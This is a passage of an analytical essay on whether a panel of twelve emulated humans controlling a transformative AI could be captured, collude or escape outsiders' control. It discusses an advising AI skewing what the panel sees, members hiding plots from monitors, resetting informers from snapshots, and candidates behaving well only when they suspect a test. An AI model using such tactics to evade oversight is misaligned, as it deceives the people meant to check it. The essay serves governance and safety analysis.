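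Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole used principal-agent theory to explain capture in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, a regulatory agency between Congress and a firm can learn things about the firm that Congress does not know, so the firm has a reason to buy the agency's silence. They found that an interest group has more power when it wants inefficient regulation, and they measure inefficiency by how much less Congress knows than the industry. Their remedy is to reduce what the group stands to gain, in particular by letting a regulated firm keep less of any money it saves.

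If a panel takes the agency's place, the firm could be the company that runs the panel's hardware. Running the twelve members at a speed-up of 5 costs an estimated $480,000 an hour. Suppose outsiders pay the operator that amount, but the true cost is 20% lower, and the panel knows this while outsiders don't. The panel's silence is worth about $840 million a year to the operator. If the contract instead reimbursed actual costs and let the operator keep a tenth of any saving, the panel's silence would be worth $84 million a year. The operator would also have less reason to save money, but outsiders may accept that because the panel would be harder to bribe.

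Besides using money to influence the panel, the operator could promise to run members faster, or threaten to restart a stubborn one from an older snapshot. Outsiders who let an operator discipline the panel therefore need to split that power, or the panel will end up serving the operator.

The AI's developer fits Stigler's description best. It is compact, has a lot of money at stake in the panel's rules, and knows more about the system than anyone else. The members could hardly check the developer's advice on what the AI can safely do unless they had enough subjective time and access to study the system themselves.

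Templates and their families have a different hold on panel members, which comes from shared memories. A template who died in the scan cannot ask for anything, but under Cole Wyeth's plan each member would have a living counterpart with the same childhood and friends. Either way, the member remembers the template's spouse and children as their own. This form of capture would probably be common but do little harm, because a family's wants are limited and outsiders can watch twelve families closely. It becomes seriously harmful when a family asks for power or acts as a go-between for somebody richer.

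The AI that advises the panel could capture it without offering the members anything. If training left the AI with aims of its own, it could choose which facts the members see and which options they compare. The members would have no other adviser of similar ability, and their reports to outsiders would contain the same bias. Human ministers have this problem with their civil servants on a smaller scale, but they can ask the opposition, the newspapers or another department. This is the most serious of the four routes to capture because the panel and outsiders might never notice it. It gets worse whenever the members replace a human source of information with the AI.

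### Paying a few supporters or serving everyone

Somebody who wants power for its own sake still has to keep it. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow explain rulers' conduct by the number of supporters they need. The selectorate is everyone with some formal say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. A ruler can reward the coalition with private goods, such as cash and privileges for its members alone, or with public goods, such as safety and clean water for everybody. Private goods make sense when the coalition is small, but as it grows, each supporter's share shrinks until public goods are the cheaper way to keep them happy.

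Suppose the panel has $8 trillion to spend, or $1,000 for each of its 8 billion outsiders. Each dollar of public spending creates two dollars' worth of benefit, spread evenly. If the panel spends everything on public goods, everyone gains $2,000.

| Supporters the panel needs | Private payment to each | Benefit to each from public goods | Supporters prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion voters | $1,600 | $2,000 | Public goods |
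| 1 million soldiers and staff | $8 million | $2,000 | Private payment |
| 7 of its own 12 members | $1.1 trillion | $2,000 | Private payment |

The turning point is at 4 billion supporters, half the outsiders. If N people share the public goods and each dollar of spending creates v dollars of benefit, W supporters prefer public goods only if W is greater than N/v. With a million supporters, v would have to exceed 8,000, and very few public projects return that much. The calculation leaves out that real rulers mix the two kinds of reward and that members may care about outsiders for their own sake. It shows only what members' interest in staying in power would push them to do.

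The size of the selectorate, the pool from which a ruler can draw supporters, matters as well. If the pool is large and the ruler needs only a few supporters, each one is easy to replace and will settle for less. In a rigged election, millions of people may be registered to vote while the ruler depends on only a small circle. Even if all 8 billion outsiders could vote for the panel, the election would give them little power if the panel could ignore the result. Copying could also enlarge the pool of possible panel members. If an operator or chairperson could fill any seat with a more docile snapshot, the other members would have a strong reason to obey.

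A panel of only twelve may protect its members from a dictator among them, since, as its defenders might argue, each member must be hard to replace and all will watch one another. But this gives the members no reason to provide clean water to people outside the panel.

### When nobody has to be paid

A ruler who needed no supporters would not even have to make private payments. No human ruler has been in this position, because even the most brutal dictator needs people to guard him, collect taxes and arrest his enemies, and these people may refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials, so that a small group could seize and hold a country without persuading many others to help.

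The argument also applies to rulers who already hold power lawfully. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, points out that advanced economies built welfare states to prevent revolution after industrialisation. Elites and masses needed each other because production and military strength depended on the size and skill of the population. With capable AI and humanoid robots, they would no longer need each other. He expects that elites would then have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and no incentive to support a basic income for people who had lost their work. He considers this unlikely but catastrophic. He gives the example of the samurai, the most skilled swordsmen in the world, who lost their place in society once conscripted peasants had rifles.

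A participant in the online discussion of Wyeth's plan made the same point about emulations. He feared that people would keep emulations on private servers and do whatever they liked to them. He thought governments would not defend the emulations' rights for long, because modern democracy owes much of its stability to citizens' ability to revolt, and emulations on a server could not revolt. He added that the argument would also apply to biological people if governments had armies of autonomous drones. Wyeth replied that nobody can predict an emulation world in such detail, and that people would put an enormous amount of thought into a plan before uploading became practical. This is a fair answer to a prediction of disaster, but Wyeth did not say what would replace the threat of revolt.

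Panel members could command the drones, but they would themselves be programs on a server that other people might switch off. That is the best reason to think they would go on needing outsiders. At a speed-up of 5, the twelve need about 240,000 H100-class chips. An H100 draws up to roughly 700 watts, so the chips alone would use up to 168 megawatts, about as much as 140,000 American homes, not counting cooling. People have to run the power stations, replace failed parts and manufacture new chips. A panel of this kind also cannot easily hide or move, whereas a dictator can flee with a few guards.

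This dependence protects outsiders less than it appears to. The panel would depend on particular outsiders, perhaps 10,000 engineers and technicians, and could treat them as its winning coalition. Paying each of them $1 million a year would cost $10 billion, which is more than twice the estimated $4.2 billion for running the members but very little for a panel that directs a transformative AI. The other 8 billion people would gain nothing from the arrangement, and outsiders as a whole would have leverage only if the engineers and technicians answered to them.

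Outsiders may also need the panel more than it needs them. Carvalho worries that an AI industry could carry out the equivalent of a national strike against a country by denying it critical applications. If the panel's AI ran hospitals, banks and food supplies, outsiders who cut its power would lose those services. A power cut is also less frightening to an emulation than hunger is to a person, because a member with a safe snapshot loses time and control but can resume later as if nothing had happened. If outsiders argued openly about whether to cut the power, a fast panel would have ample time to prepare.

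Even if the panel no longer needed people, it would still depend on AI. A comment under *AI-enabled coups* points out that somebody who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI to do it, and cannot easily use humans to control it at the same time. Members who dismissed their human staff would be in the same position. Prudent members might therefore keep some people as a check on the AI, but this would not oblige them to serve anyone else.

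### The day the dependence ends

Each of the panel's needs would end under a different condition.

| What the panel needs | Who could refuse it | What would end the need |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | Officials and company staff | AI that does their work |
| Facts about the world | People who report from the ground | Sensors and records under the panel's control |
| Enforcement | Police and soldiers | Reliable autonomous weapons |
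| Electricity | Power-station and grid workers | Power plants that robots can fuel and repair |
| Chips and spare parts | Manufacturers, shippers and technicians | Automated mines, factories and repair crews |

The panel would probably stop needing outsiders for office work first, since software can do it without a body, and for chipmaking last, because the supply chain is long and much of it is physical. Speed-up helps the members plan a factory but does not make concrete set sooner. Before the panel can make chips without outside help, it might already have stopped needing officials, informants and soldiers, and technicians could be the only outsiders whose refusal still mattered.

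The panel can stop depending on outsiders while they are still doing the work, because it can build up reserves. Suppose it has enough fuel and spare parts for two years, and its robots could take over the remaining human work in eighteen months. A strike would no longer stop it, even if outsiders still ran every power station on the day the strike began. In general, outsiders can no longer stop the panel by withholding a supply once its reserve would last longer than it would take to replace them. The panel must also be able to protect the reserve and the robots in the meantime.

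Outsiders who want to keep their leverage over the panel should therefore track the size of its reserves and its progress on replacements for their labor. Employment figures would reveal the change too late, because a panel with robots in storage might keep employing technicians until it no longer needed them.

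## Estimating whether the members would collude

Even a panel that needs nothing from outsiders can exploit them only if enough of its members cooperate. If it decides by majority, seven of the twelve would have to agree on what to take, and they would have to deceive, pay off or outvote the other five. Collusion is a secret or tacit agreement among members to serve themselves against their mandate. Economists have studied it among people in committees, firms and workshops, and some of their findings change when the colluders can be copied, restarted and sped up.

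### Why twelve can organise when 8 billion cannot

People with a common interest often fail to act on it. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gave what became economists' standard explanation. Everybody in a group enjoys the result of a common effort whether or not they helped, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. A small group can escape this problem because one member's share of the gain may justify doing the work alone, and because members notice who is shirking and can bargain with them. In a group of ten identical members, as Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) explains, each gets a tenth of the benefit of acting for the group, compared with a millionth in a group of a million.

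Suppose the panel secretly takes $8 trillion from outsiders and divides it equally. Each member gains about $667 billion, and each outsider loses $1,000. A member could work on the scheme for years and still find it well worth the effort. An outsider who spent $5,000 exposing it would spend more than he got back, even if the full $8 trillion were returned, because his share would be only $1,000.

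Olson's example of company shareholders suggests that outsiders might rarely use their right to dismiss the panel. Shareholders in a large company can legally dismiss managers who enrich themselves, but they rarely do, because whoever leads the effort bears the cost and gets only a small share of the benefit. Most attempts come from people who want to run the company themselves, and the people keenest to remove the panel might similarly be those who hope to replace it.

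Olson also cites John James, who found that in a large bank, subgroups that took action had 6.5 members on average, while those that did not had 14. By that measure, a panel of twelve is closer in size to the inactive groups, and a plot would be more likely to begin in one of its subcommittees. But the bank's secretary told James that the bank kept committees small when it expected them to act, so the figures may show only how the bank designed its committees.

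Experiments have since weakened Olson's general claim. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2018) ran laboratory games with up to 100 subjects and found that large groups could provide a public good just as well as small ones, even when one person's contribution made almost no difference. Sandler (2015), in *Collective action*, reviewed fifty years of work on Olson's propositions and concluded that whether they hold depends on details such as how much people must give up to take part and how individual contributions combine.

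Exposing a theft takes about the same effort however many victims it has, and 8 billion outsiders probably include a journalist or a rival company willing to do it alone. Keeping a theft secret requires all twelve members to stay silent, so it depends on the least loyal one. Olson's argument is a good reason to think that twelve members could start a plot, but it is weak evidence on whether they could hide one.

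### Deals between the watcher and the watched

Outsiders cannot follow a fast panel's discussions, so they would probably rely on members to report one another. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) explains why this may fail, using a model that adds a supervisor to the usual principal and agent.

In his main example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. A supervisor inspects a sample and reports to the owner, who can see only that the parts arrived. If nobody can make secret payments, the owner can pay the supervisor a fixed wage, which leaves the supervisor no reason to lie, and base the worker's pay on the reports.

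Now suppose the worker can secretly reward the supervisor. The worker earns 100 after a good report and 60 after a bad one, so a false good report is worth 40 to him, and any bribe below 40 leaves both men better off. If the supervisor's pay also depends on the report, the two can choose whichever report brings them the most money in total and split it. In this extreme case the owner learns nothing from the report and might as well not employ a supervisor. He does better if he can observe something else that depends on quality, such as customers' complaints.

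Colluders usually reward each other with favours, because money would be too easy to trace. Tirole cites studies of French workplaces in which foremen covered for their workers and got a quieter workshop in return. Defence contractors offer jobs to officials they have dealt with, and can claim to have hired them for their talent. On a panel whose members supervise one another, two members could each stay silent about the other's extra copies. An audit of the panel's spending would not reveal the deal, because no money would change hands.

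Tirole also asks why a supervisor would side with the worker when he could make a similar deal with the owner. One reason is that the worker knows what the supervisor saw and can tell whether he kept his promise, while the owner usually cannot. Another is that the supervisor and worker tend to spend more time together. Courts do not enforce secret bargains, so the partners need future dealings in which they can reward or punish each other. Members of a fast panel would know far more about one another than outsiders do, and would spend far more time together.

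*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds to Tirole's model the possibility that a supervisor agrees in advance not to inspect. This arrangement is attractive for a panel because members who never open one another's logs can truthfully say they have seen nothing wrong. Outsiders therefore need proof that each inspection took place as well as a report of what it found.

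### The odds that somebody talks

Suppose all twelve members know of a plot, and each would report it with probability 0.2. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.8 multiplied by itself twelve times, or about 7%, so at least one reports it 93% of the time. In general, if the panel contains k minds that decide independently, the chance of a report is

1 − (0.8)^k.

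Twelve members may make fewer than twelve independent decisions about whether to report. If they come from three close circles of friends, and each circle always reacts as one, the number of independent decisions, k, is 3 and the chance of at least one report falls to 49%. If all twelve are copies of one template and react identically, k is 1 and the chance is only 20%. The average number of reports is 2.4 in every case, but outsiders need only one, and identical copies produce either twelve or none.

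The 0.2 is invented, but for any probability between 0 and 1, adding independent members makes it more likely that at least one will report. Designers should therefore be wary of recruiting members who already know and admire one another, as Cole Wyeth's second batch of uploads probably would. A shared source of advice could also make members less independent. If the panel's AI convinced one honest member that a secret seizure of power was for the outsiders' own good, the same argument might convince the rest.

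The plotters could also tell fewer people. If only the seven members of a bare majority know, the chance of a report is 79% even when all seven decide independently. That chance would be lower still if the leader could identify the most discreet members and approach them.

### The price of an informer

Outsiders can offer a reward for reporting, but it has to be worth more than the plot. Let c be what a member gains from the plot in each period, and let d be the weight the member puts on the next period compared with this one. A member who stays silent expects

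c + cd + cd² + … = c/(1 − d),

so the reward must exceed c/(1 − d). If c is 2 and d is 0.75, any reward above 8 is enough. If d is 0.99, it takes more than 200.

The weight d is close to 1 when members are patient and expect to stay in office for a long time. Long tenure therefore raises the reward needed to get a member to inform, which is one argument for fixed terms. Like a penalty, a reward is worth less to a fast member if it comes late. If a period is one subjective year and outsiders take six calendar months to pay, an informer with a speed-up of 100 waits fifty subjective years, and the reward needed rises from 200 to about 330.

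The reward needed to make a member confess is much smaller if members distrust one another. Suppose d is 0.99, but each member thinks there is a 20% chance in every period that somebody else will report the plot and end the gains. The next period is then worth only 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792 as much as this one, and a reward of about 10 is enough. If outsiders also punish the members who did not come forward, a penalty of just over 10 makes the plot worthless, and a member would confess without a reward. Competition authorities use this kind of pressure when they offer leniency to the first cartel member to confess.

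Choosing members who think independently therefore raises the chance that somebody reports out of conscience, and the fear of such a report reduces what outsiders must pay to win over the others. Twelve copies who can predict one another's behaviour have much less to fear, so outsiders might have to pay close to the full 200.

### What happens to an informer

These calculations assume that an informer who learns of a plot will still know of it tomorrow, as a human office worker would. On a panel of emulations, whoever controls the snapshots could restart her from a state saved before she found out. She would then sincerely tell an investigator that she knew of no plot. If the emulations run 100 times faster than humans, this could happen before an outsider had read her message. A report must therefore leave the panel's machines as soon as she makes it, and the outsiders who receive it need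 a way to protect her current state.

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon mentions the same technique as a way to control people. An emulation who starts to feel differently can "reboot from disk", and Salamon jokes that Big Brother could use this to keep your goals the way he wants them. Outsiders could also restore all twelve members to a state from before the plot, but the same people in the same position might well plot again.

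The members' long time together would also put pressure on each of them not to inform on the others. Olson notes that groups of friends can reward loyalty with acceptance and punish disloyalty by shutting people out. At a speed-up of 100, a member can't hold an ordinary conversation with anyone living at normal human speed, so her eleven colleagues are her only human company unless other emulations run as fast as she does. If they refused to speak to her for one calendar year, she would spend a subjective century alone.

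On the other hand, a century gives members time to quarrel or change their minds. If each of twelve independent members had a 1% chance of reporting the plot in any subjective year, the first report would come after about nine subjective years on average, or just over a calendar month at a speed-up of 100. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because a person who has kept a secret for nine years is more likely than most to keep it for a tenth.

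Copies of one person would not necessarily be loyal to one another. Their shared character makes them likely to react alike, but a selfish person is no more generous to his copies than to anyone else. The egoist in the discussion of Wei Dai's essay, for example, put his own pleasure ahead of his copy's. Twelve copies of such a person might all try to claim the reward for informing.

### Shulman's superorganisms

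Shulman (2010) thinks that loyalty among copies could go much further than keeping a secret. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* describes superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, and argues that an unregulated economy would tend to produce them.

His argument starts from the premise that workers who accept being deleted are useful. An employer could save such a worker at her most productive moment, make a fresh copy for each short task and delete it when the task is done. Or the employer could train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Emulations who care about their own survival would try to escape.

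Some people might accept these terms. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that people survive a teletransporter that destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with this view might regard deletion as no worse than losing the memory of one evening. Others might not expect to survive deletion but accept it for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Before being copied, even an egoist who cares only about his future selves would want to make those selves care about one another.

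The group also needs to know that its members are loyal. It could test copies in staged situations and examine their software directly. Experience might still change their values, so members would agree to be deleted after a short time and replaced with new copies made from the tested snapshot.

In an open market, people would keep copying good workers until wages fell to the cost of running them. A group with even a modest advantage could then outbid everyone else for hardware. A country that banned the practice might fall behind one that allowed it. Shulman concludes that competition would make superorganisms dominant unless a worldwide authority prevented it. A single superorganism could staff an army, civil service and police force with billions of copies that share the same loyalties. He thinks this power could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

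The economist Robin Hanson, who has written at length about a future economy of emulations, was not convinced. In *Shulman On Superorgs* (Hanson, 2011), he observes that organisms and human organisations achieve much more loyalty on a small scale than on a large one, and that a team or a firm shares more values than a nation does. He doubts that a mind's values are like a small file that can be copied into every part of a large system. Parts that adapt to different conditions may also come to value different things, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of effort. A group that keeps returning to one snapshot avoids this problem but loses most of what its copies learn, since there may be no way to merge their separate skills into one mind.

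Hanson also thinks that property, contracts and trade can provide most of the benefits more easily. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. This requires people who accept such bargains peacefully, but they need not be devoted to a collective. In a note added to the essay, he grants that many workers would be copies of the same highly trained emulation and would find it a bit easier to coordinate, but he sees no reason to expect easier coordination on much larger scales.

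Both men were writing about whole economies. An appointed panel of twelve satisfies only some of Shulman's premises.

| Shulman's premise | Twelve different people | Twelve copies of one person |
|---|---|---|
| Members are copies of one another | No | Yes |
| They accept deletion for the group | Unlikely | Depends on the template |
| Somebody can test their loyalty and reset them | Yes, with control of the snapshots | Yes, and one set of tests covers them all |
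| Competition eliminates less devoted groups | No | No |

Without competition, nothing pushes the panel towards self-sacrifice. Shulman's argument then shows only that somebody could build a superorganism and put it in charge, and designers can avoid that by appointing different people instead of copies of one person. If they do appoint copies, Hanson's reply gives little reason to think the members wouldn't collude. His doubts concern very large groups, but a panel of twelve is a small team, and he agrees that people in small teams can share values and loyalty. Collusion also demands much less of members than a superorganism does, because they would only have to keep quiet about a profitable scheme, not be willing to die for the group.

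Even a panel of twelve different people could use a superorganism as its staff. If a million copies of one devoted official replaced the civil servants and police, the panel would no longer need people who might refuse its orders. Hanson's objection about scale applies here, since a million copies doing different jobs would gradually diverge. But resetting them often would prevent this, and a panel that wanted obedience might accept losing some of their skill.

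### Members who can inspect one another

Emulations could perhaps prove to each other that they will keep a conspiracy secret, which humans cannot do, because an emulation's mental states are data that others can examine. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* suggests that emulations could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states of activity. Conspirators who did this every week could enforce their promises to each other, even though no court would uphold them.

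They could also choose accomplices more safely. A member who obtained a colleague's snapshot could start a copy, describe the plot to it, watch how it reacted and then delete it without the colleague ever knowing. Suppose each of the twelve members has an 80% chance of being someone who would stay silent. A plotter who had to tell all twelve without testing them would face a 93% chance that at least one would report the plot. A plotter who could test them in secret would have a 98% chance of finding at least seven who would stay silent, and could approach only those. The remaining members might still notice something wrong, but they would have no invitation to report.

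The same technology could expose a plot if the right people used it. Shulman describes an inspection system for two states that distrust each other, each governed by its own superorganism. Copies from both sides form a joint team, which runs inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering. Each inspector can raise the alarm independently. To prevent inspectors from sending hidden codes, the system allows them only short, public messages. It also regularly restarts them from saved states so that they cannot take home secrets that would help in an attack.

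A panel could adapt this system by forming inspection teams from members who disagree with each other, plus an emulation chosen by outsiders. Restarting an inspector erases what it has seen, so any alarm must reach outsiders before the restart. Members should also have no private access to one another's snapshots, since private inspection lets plotters test recruits and enforce their promises.

Honest members may have good reasons to dislike having their minds inspected. *The Age of Em* predicts that most emulations will fear theft of their minds, partly because it would expose their secrets. Joint inspections could be limited to signs of a plot if there were a way to distinguish those signs from a member's other thoughts. Nobody yet knows how to do that with an emulated brain, and a crude test would flag innocent members or miss guilty ones.

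### Would rivals let outsiders in?

The main reason to expect collusion to be difficult is that the members would disagree. Wyeth relies on this to keep any sociopaths among his uploads in check, and it would probably work against a few bad appointments. Suppose one candidate in ten would abuse power from the start and selection catches none of them. The chance that seven or more of the twelve members are abusers is about 1 in 20,000 if they are chosen independently, but 1 in 10 if they are copies of one template.

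The odds are much worse if holding office changes people. If half of all appointees would become self-serving, the chance of a self-serving majority is 39%, even with twelve independent members. Given the experiments on power and greed, this is a more realistic worry than a panel full of sociopaths.

Designers could make members compete with one another. Tirole suggests a reward of fixed size that a supervisor divides among the people he supervises. The supervisor cannot help all of them by exaggerating their performance, because giving one person more leaves less for the others. But, as Tirole notes, the supervisor can still favour a few friends.

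Rivals can fight over almost everything and still agree to keep others out. Adam Smith, whom Olson quotes, wrote that when people of the same trade meet, "the conversation ends in a conspiracy against the public". Firms that compete for customers all gain from a rule that keeps new firms out of the market. The people who would have started those firms can seldom organise against the rule, because they do not yet belong to the trade. People who would become emulations or panel members if the panel allowed it are in the same position. They are scattered among 8 billion others, and most don't know they would have been chosen.

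A panel can stay closed without any conspiracy. Suppose it splits into two factions of six, and both sincerely want to admit more members. Each proposes people who share its views, and the other votes against them, so no outsider gets a seat. An informer would have no secret to reveal, and an inspector who looked into the members' minds would find only good intentions. A secret theft by twelve unrelated people would probably be discovered, but this exclusion could continue in public for as long as the panel exists.

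A faction that keeps losing is the most likely to break the deadlock. If seven members always outvote the other five, the five have a reason to offer outsiders seats in exchange for support. But the offer makes sense only if outsiders have something to give, such as votes that count or control over the hardware. If they have nothing to give, the five would do better to make a deal with the seven.

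## Choosing the members, testing them and dividing their powers

Panel members can carry out a plot only if enough of them are willing, and the panel's designers influence how many are willing before the panel first meets. The designers decide who appoints the members, how to test them, and whether one body should hold all the power. The evidence about appointments comes from human governments, and nearly everything written about testing and supervising emulations is argument rather than evidence.

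### Who should pick the twelve?

Rule by a few people chosen for their wisdom and goodness is an old idea, which political theorists call guardianship. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued against it in a lecture in Chile. *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985) traces the idea from Plato and Confucius to Lenin's vanguard party, then tests it against the record of the Americans who controlled nuclear weapons.

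Guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and virtue, by which Dahl means the ability and the will to pursue the public good. Nuclear planners had to judge whether a government may ever risk a war that would kill millions, and he sees no reason to think they were better at this than anyone else. Their technical record was poor. The United States put several warheads on each missile, the Soviet Union did the same, and arms control became harder, as critics had predicted from common sense. In 1982 the warning centre for American air defence still had no reliable emergency power supply. Dahl suggests that anyone who claims general wisdom should explain their policies in a dozen fields and let specialists in each field examine the answers.

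On virtue, he objects that the people could take back the guardians' power only by revolution. He adds that no regime has found a satisfactory way to identify, recruit and train guardians, or to remove the ones who fail.

Emulation weakens part of this case. A member running at 100 times human speed could study twelve fields for ten subjective years each in about fourteen months, and testers can examine an emulation in ways they cannot examine a person. But extra study would not give the members special authority on moral questions, and power that outsiders cannot take back is dangerous however well the members know their subjects.

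In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko rejects Dahl's arguments and concludes that the moral case for universal suffrage is doubtful, because governing takes virtues and skills that some people have more of than others. The premise is surely true, but it doesn't help a designer who can't reliably recognise those people.

Bagg's *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power* instead defends democracy as the political order that a single class, group or individual is least likely to capture. By that standard, designers should ask how hard it would be for one group to fill seven of the twelve seats. Selection by experts does badly on this test because the people who know enough to assess an emulation would probably work for the companies that make them, and many would know the candidates personally.

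If states appointed the members, they would choose people loyal to them. Rival loyalties would make a joint plot harder, but twelve seats would leave most of the nearly 200 states without one, and a dictator's appointee would answer to the dictator. Voters could give the members a mandate that no committee can. However, elections attract people who want power, and voters would be judging the template, while the emulation may differ from that person.

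### Drawing lots

People chosen by lottery don't have to campaign and owe nobody a favour for their selection. A lottery can also select people who would never seek power. Ancient Athens filled its council of 500 by lot and examined the people drawn before they took office, but it elected its generals.

Suppose 10% of all people would exploit outsiders if they sat on the panel, compared with 40% of those who volunteer for it. Designers could screen volunteers with a test that catches 80% of the exploiters and wrongly rejects 10% of everyone else. Out of 100 volunteers, 8 exploiters and 54 others would pass, so exploiters would make up about 13% of the remaining pool.

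| Where the twelve come from | Exploiters in the pool | At least one on the panel | Seven or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 10% | 72% | 0.005% |
| Volunteers | 40% | 99.8% | 16% |
| Screened volunteers | 13% | 81% | 0.03% |
| Screened random draw | 2.4% | 25% | About 3 in a billion |

The percentages of exploiters are invented, and the calculation assumes twelve different people with independent failings, an assumption that copies of one template would not meet. But it still shows that a fairly good screen only brings volunteers close to the result of a lottery with no screening. It also shows that a panel will probably include at least one exploiter, so no member should have sole control of anything dangerous, such as the snapshots.

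A second screen helps only if it catches exploiters the first one missed. If the two worked independently, the share of exploiters among the volunteers who pass would fall to about 3%. If every exploiter who passed the first screen also passed the second, the share would rise slightly, to 14%, because the second would still reject a tenth of the honest candidates.

The lottery's advantage depends on people accepting when they are drawn. If exploiters accept six times as often as others, a pool with 10% exploiters produces a group of accepters with 40%, the same share as among volunteers. This could easily happen, because the usual scan would kill the template and most people would decline. Forcing them to accept would be unacceptable. A method that leaves the template alive, as Cole Wyeth proposes, would therefore make a lottery much more useful.

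Twelve randomly chosen people are also too few to represent humanity. A group that makes up 5% of the world's population, or 400 million people, would have no member on 54% of such panels. Designers could divide the world into twelve regions and draw one member from each, but many minorities would still have no member.

### Wise members or typical ones

In his 2025 exchange with Wei Dai, Wyeth suggested choosing the first few batches of uploads for their philosophical competence, so that they would not make an early mistake permanent. Dai agreed that this would ease one of his fears, that people with the resources of entire stars or galaxies might do terrible things or waste most of what they could achieve. But he expected many people to oppose the plan because the candidates would not share humanity's views. For example, he said atheists would be heavily overrepresented because philosophical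 skill goes together with atheism.

Suppose four fifths of outsiders are religious, but only one fifth of the candidates who pass a philosophy test. A panel of twelve drawn at random from the outsiders would have a religious majority 98% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a panel drawn at random from the candidates who passed. The philosophers might be correct about religion and still have no right to decide the question for billions of people who would never have chosen them.

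After a panel is appointed, making it more skilled is easier than making it more representative. Members drawn by lot could study ethics, economics and the AI at high speed before taking their seats. Whoever wrote the syllabus would have great influence over them, so rival teachers should share the job. If designers insist on a philosophy test, they would do better to set a modest pass mark and draw lots among those who pass than to appoint the twelve highest scorers.

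### Trying out a copy

Testers could observe an emulation's behavior repeatedly from the same starting point, whereas a committee that interviews a person sees it only once. They could start a copy from the emulation's snapshot, place it in a virtual office where it believes it has taken its seat, and have somebody offer it a bribe. They could then repeat the test with another copy, changing the size of the bribe or the risk of discovery. Every copy begins with the motives stored in the snapshot, as Shulman points out, so its conduct is evidence about the emulation that will serve.

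Copies would also allow a cleaner test of judgement. Dahl describes an experiment about an epidemic that will kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 but otherwise saves nobody. Most people choose the first programme, but most choose the second when the experimenter words the same options differently. Sophisticated subjects switch as readily as naive ones. Testers could give each wording to a different copy of a candidate and find out whether that person is consistent.

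If copies of a candidate resist temptation in all of n independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that the candidate gives in less than 3/n of the time. Three hundred clean trials would put the rate below 1%. But a member who runs at 100 times human speed and meets one serious temptation each subjective month would meet 1,200 in a calendar year. With a 1% chance of giving in each time, she would almost certainly give in at least once. To be confident that the risk for the whole year is below 1%, testers would need about 360,000 clean trials. This calculation assumes that each temptation carries an independent chance of failure, which may overstate the risk for someone of settled character.

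At a speed-up of 5 and $40,000 an hour, a trial that lasts one subjective day costs about $190,000. Three hundred of them would cost $58 million per candidate, and 360,000 would cost $69 billion. A one-day trial cannot reveal the kind of slow corruption that honest leaders underwent in the dictator-game experiments. To look for it by following a single copy through ten subjective years would take two calendar years and cost about $700 million.

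### The candidate who suspects a test

All this assumes that the copy believes the situation is real. Suppose a self-interested candidate thinks there is a probability s that she is in a trial. Abusing her position would gain her G if the seat is real and cost her L if it is not. She abuses it only if

(1 − s)·G > s·L.

If G is nine times L, she behaves whenever she thinks a trial is more than 90% likely. She would pass, take her seat, and start abusing her position once she became confident that it was real. Testers cannot simply hide the programme from her, because a template who has not heard of the trials cannot consent to them. But testers could ask templates to agree to trials in general without describing any of them, much as psychologists do when an experiment involves deception.

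Her uncertainty could also help deter abuse after she is appointed. If a candidate goes through 300 trials and one real term of office, and cannot tell them apart, she should think it 99.7% likely that she is in a trial. G would then have to be more than 300 times L before she risked an abuse. This protection would weaken as she saw things that testers could not fake. Testers can convincingly fake a bribe in a virtual office, but years of world news and the work of an AI more capable than any they have would be much harder to fake.

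### What the copies are owed

If a faithful emulation has the moral status of a person, a trial may deceive a person, frighten her and then end her life. Some candidates might agree in advance to have their copies deleted. Others would not, and a copy facing deletion might object even if the candidate had agreed.

About 62% of candidates would pass the screen in the example, so testers would need about 19 volunteers to fill twelve seats. Giving each volunteer 300 trials would create 5,700 copies. Running them all at once would take 114 million H100-class chips, more than the whole world is forecast to have at the end of 2027, so nobody could honestly promise every copy a normal life straight away.

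In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what is owed to emulations used in dangerous work. He would use only volunteers, let them withdraw at any time, and give them comfortable surroundings with plenty of sleep and recreation. Operators could store those who withdraw and commit to restarting them in much better conditions once the dangerous period is over. He adds that operators must not cheat, for example by making the emulations afraid of being halted.

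A copy that does not know it is in a trial cannot ask to leave, so testers could let every copy resign from its supposed office at any time and end the trial if it does. A body separate from both the testers and the panel should keep the stored copies. The testers would save money by neglecting them, and the panel's members might put their hundreds of near-identical siblings ahead of everyone else waiting for hardware.

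### Bostrom's tiers of emulations

Tests of the original person reveal less about an emulation that engineers later make cleverer. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book, notes that people understand emulations better than other machine minds but have less idea how modified emulations would behave. Engineers might also try to improve the members' motives directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs. Bostrom mentions that MDMA may temporarily increase empathy and oxytocin may increase trust, although the effects vary a great deal between people and situations.

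For such changes he proposes an institution made of emulations, which works as follows.

1. Engineers give a new enhancement to a small number of the emulations.
2. Emulations who have not received it study how it affects those who have.
3. If the reviewers are satisfied that it has not corrupted anyone, the others receive it too.
4. If it has, the corrupted emulations get no more enhancements and take no part in important decisions. Engineers can also pause them or restore them to an earlier state.
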